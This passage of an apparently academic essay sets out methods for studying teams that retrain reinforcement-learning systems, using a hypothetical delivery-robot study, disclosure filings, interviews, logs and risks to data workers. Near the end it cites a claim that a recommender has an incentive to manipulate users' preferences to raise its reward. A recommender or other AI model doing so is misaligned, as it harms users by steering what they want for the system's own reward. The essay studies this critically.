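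Making disclosure compulsory might not be enough. Mehta and colleagues cite two scholars who read part of a filing, made under China's registration system, on the algorithm behind trending searches on the social network Weibo. The scholars found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. Mehta and colleagues, who include the lead author of the original proposal, also criticise Reward Reports for not tracking a system's performance over time, and suggest adding standard measurements at regular intervals.

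The template makes a good interview guide even if teams don't adopt it. A researcher could ask several members of a team to fill it in separately and treat any disagreement as a finding, such as when the engineer lists speed as the goal and the manager lists safety.

### Choosing a method

No single method covers all five questions, mainly because the people who know why a system changed are rarely the ones who experience the results.

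| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | How a team argues about rewards and settles on an explanation | Slow, and usually limited to one site |
| Interviews | People's reasons, pay and instructions | Memory, and the wish to look competent |
| Analysis of recorded interaction | How teacher and system respond to each other | Does not show what either has learned |
| Log analysis | Changes across many users and versions | Omits whatever nobody logged |
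| Field experiment | Whether a change caused an effect | Exposes people to the change |

Interviews are the easiest method to arrange. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) used hour-long interviews in which people who design data-labelling projects described particular projects, including the goal, the scale and who did the labelling. Answers about a particular project are easier to check than general opinions. A researcher could ask an engineer to go through the last three reward changes with the log open, instead of asking how the team usually chooses rewards.

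Logs and experiments work best together. Logs of ordinary days cannot show whether the robot responds to crowds or to the time of day. An experiment can, but it would not show that the managers had skipped such tests to save time, which someone who had sat in on their meetings might know.

### An illustrative study of one team

In a hypothetical study, a researcher follows the six people responsible for the delivery robot through three rounds of retraining. The robot does not learn between rounds. She interviews each person separately before and after each round, for a total of 36 interviews. In each interview she asks, "Why does the robot take the corridor when the lobby is busy at nine in the morning?" She also asks what change would send it through the lobby, and how they know.

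She then tests each version in a simulator, so that nobody gets hit, and scores it with Rachum and colleagues' contrastive measure, which is the probability of taking the corridor on a busy morning minus the probability on an empty one.

| Version | What the team changed | Busy morning | Empty morning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet; the penalty is 20 | corridor | lobby | 1 |
| 2 | Cut the penalty to 10 | lobby | lobby | 0 |
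| 3 | Restored the penalty, but trained only on ordinary days | corridor | corridor | 0 |
| 4 | Added days with empty mornings and busy evenings | corridor | lobby | 1 |

On ordinary days in this building, the lobby is busy every morning and empty every evening, so version 3 looks like a return to version 1. The team would probably conclude that restoring the penalty had restored the old behaviour. However, the explanation "because the lobby was busy" is true of version 1 but not of version 3. Version 2 no longer takes the corridor, so anyone who still explains why the robot does is describing an earlier version.

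The interview after the first round and the one before the second are both about version 2, so if someone's explanation changes between them, retraining cannot be the reason. They may have talked to a colleague or seen the robot do something surprising. The researcher should therefore sit in on team meetings and note whose explanation the others adopt.

Researchers should write the scoring rules in advance. Each answer may include claims about what the robot responds to, its reward and its training, and researchers should check these separately. They can use the simulator to test claims about what the robot responds to, and the reward-change history and training log to test claims about the reward and training. Proving that a particular change caused the behaviour would require retraining without it, preferably with several random seeds.

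The interviews could also change the team's work. After hearing the same question several times, an engineer might try an empty morning herself. Interviewing a second team only at the start and the end would help show whether this had happened. Studying two teams could not show how common outdated explanations are, but it could show how one stays in use after the policy changes.

### What can go wrong

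Companies may refuse access or limit it. The short-video platform gave Luo and colleagues detailed logs but would not tell them how much it had boosted the sleep videos. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, so they relied mostly on participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. They also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Companies that grant access may be those with the least to hide, so researchers should report which companies refused and what the others withheld.

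Workers take risks when they talk about their jobs. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, and she asked the reporter to use a false name because she feared retaliation. According to an article reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several had complained about pay differences and conditions. Researchers should recruit raters through unions or worker groups instead of employers, and should never contact them on a work computer. Recruiting through these groups could bias the sample, since people with grievances may be more likely to join them.

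People also revise their reasons once they know the outcome. If the robot hits someone after the penalty falls to 10, a manager may sincerely remember having had doubts. At the end of the example study, the researcher could ask the manager to recall her first explanation, then compare her answer with the recording. The researcher should not treat every difference as dishonesty, because people sometimes understand what a decision meant only after they see its results.

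Talk of what a system "wants" requires similar care. A researcher who hears an engineer say "It wants to avoid people" learns something about how the engineer thinks, which may affect what the team does next. But the remark also implies that the robot would stay out of a crowded corridor. The robot would drive straight in, because at the junction it registers only the lobby. Researchers can make the same mistake. When Carroll and colleagues write that a recommender has an incentive to manipulate users, they mean that changing people's preferences would raise its reward. The system could change those preferences without representing them, let alone intending to change them.

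### Is existing research on algorithms enough?

A sociologist might reply that none of this needs a new programme. Researchers have long studied secrecy, insecure data work and the power of platforms, and they know that algorithms change the world they measure. In predictive policing, for example, software sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, and the patrols then record more arrests there. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers low wages, unpaid training and unclear evaluation, and its methods would work equally well whether the ratings trained a classifier or an agent.

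Much of this is right, and a study of raters that ignored existing research on labour would be poor. But Gilbert and colleagues overstate the contrast between reinforcement learning and ordinary machine learning. They write in their white paper that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning lie in how designers specify the task. A hospital that trains a classifier to predict costs instead of illness has also specified the wrong task. Gilbert and colleagues recognise that the boundary is blurred, since they describe companies' repeated retraining of ordinary models to meet a goal as a human-driven form of reinforcement learning.

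Existing designs often lack a way to follow the system as it changes. An evaluation that ended with the sleep campaign would have missed the weeks of extra use that followed. A study that only switched off a feed's algorithm, as on Facebook and Instagram, could miss what the algorithm had done to people when they first used it. An interviewer who asked the robot's team for an explanation only once would not have learned that it was true of one version and false of another. *The Societal Implications of Deep RL* (2021) calls for experts in AI, social science and policy to work together. These cases suggest a practical reason for doing so, since someone has to know which versions to save and which tests to run before the evidence disappears.

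A single round of interviews and tests may be enough if a company trained its robot once, switched learning off and never changed the reward. The researcher should check the logs before assuming that these conditions hold.
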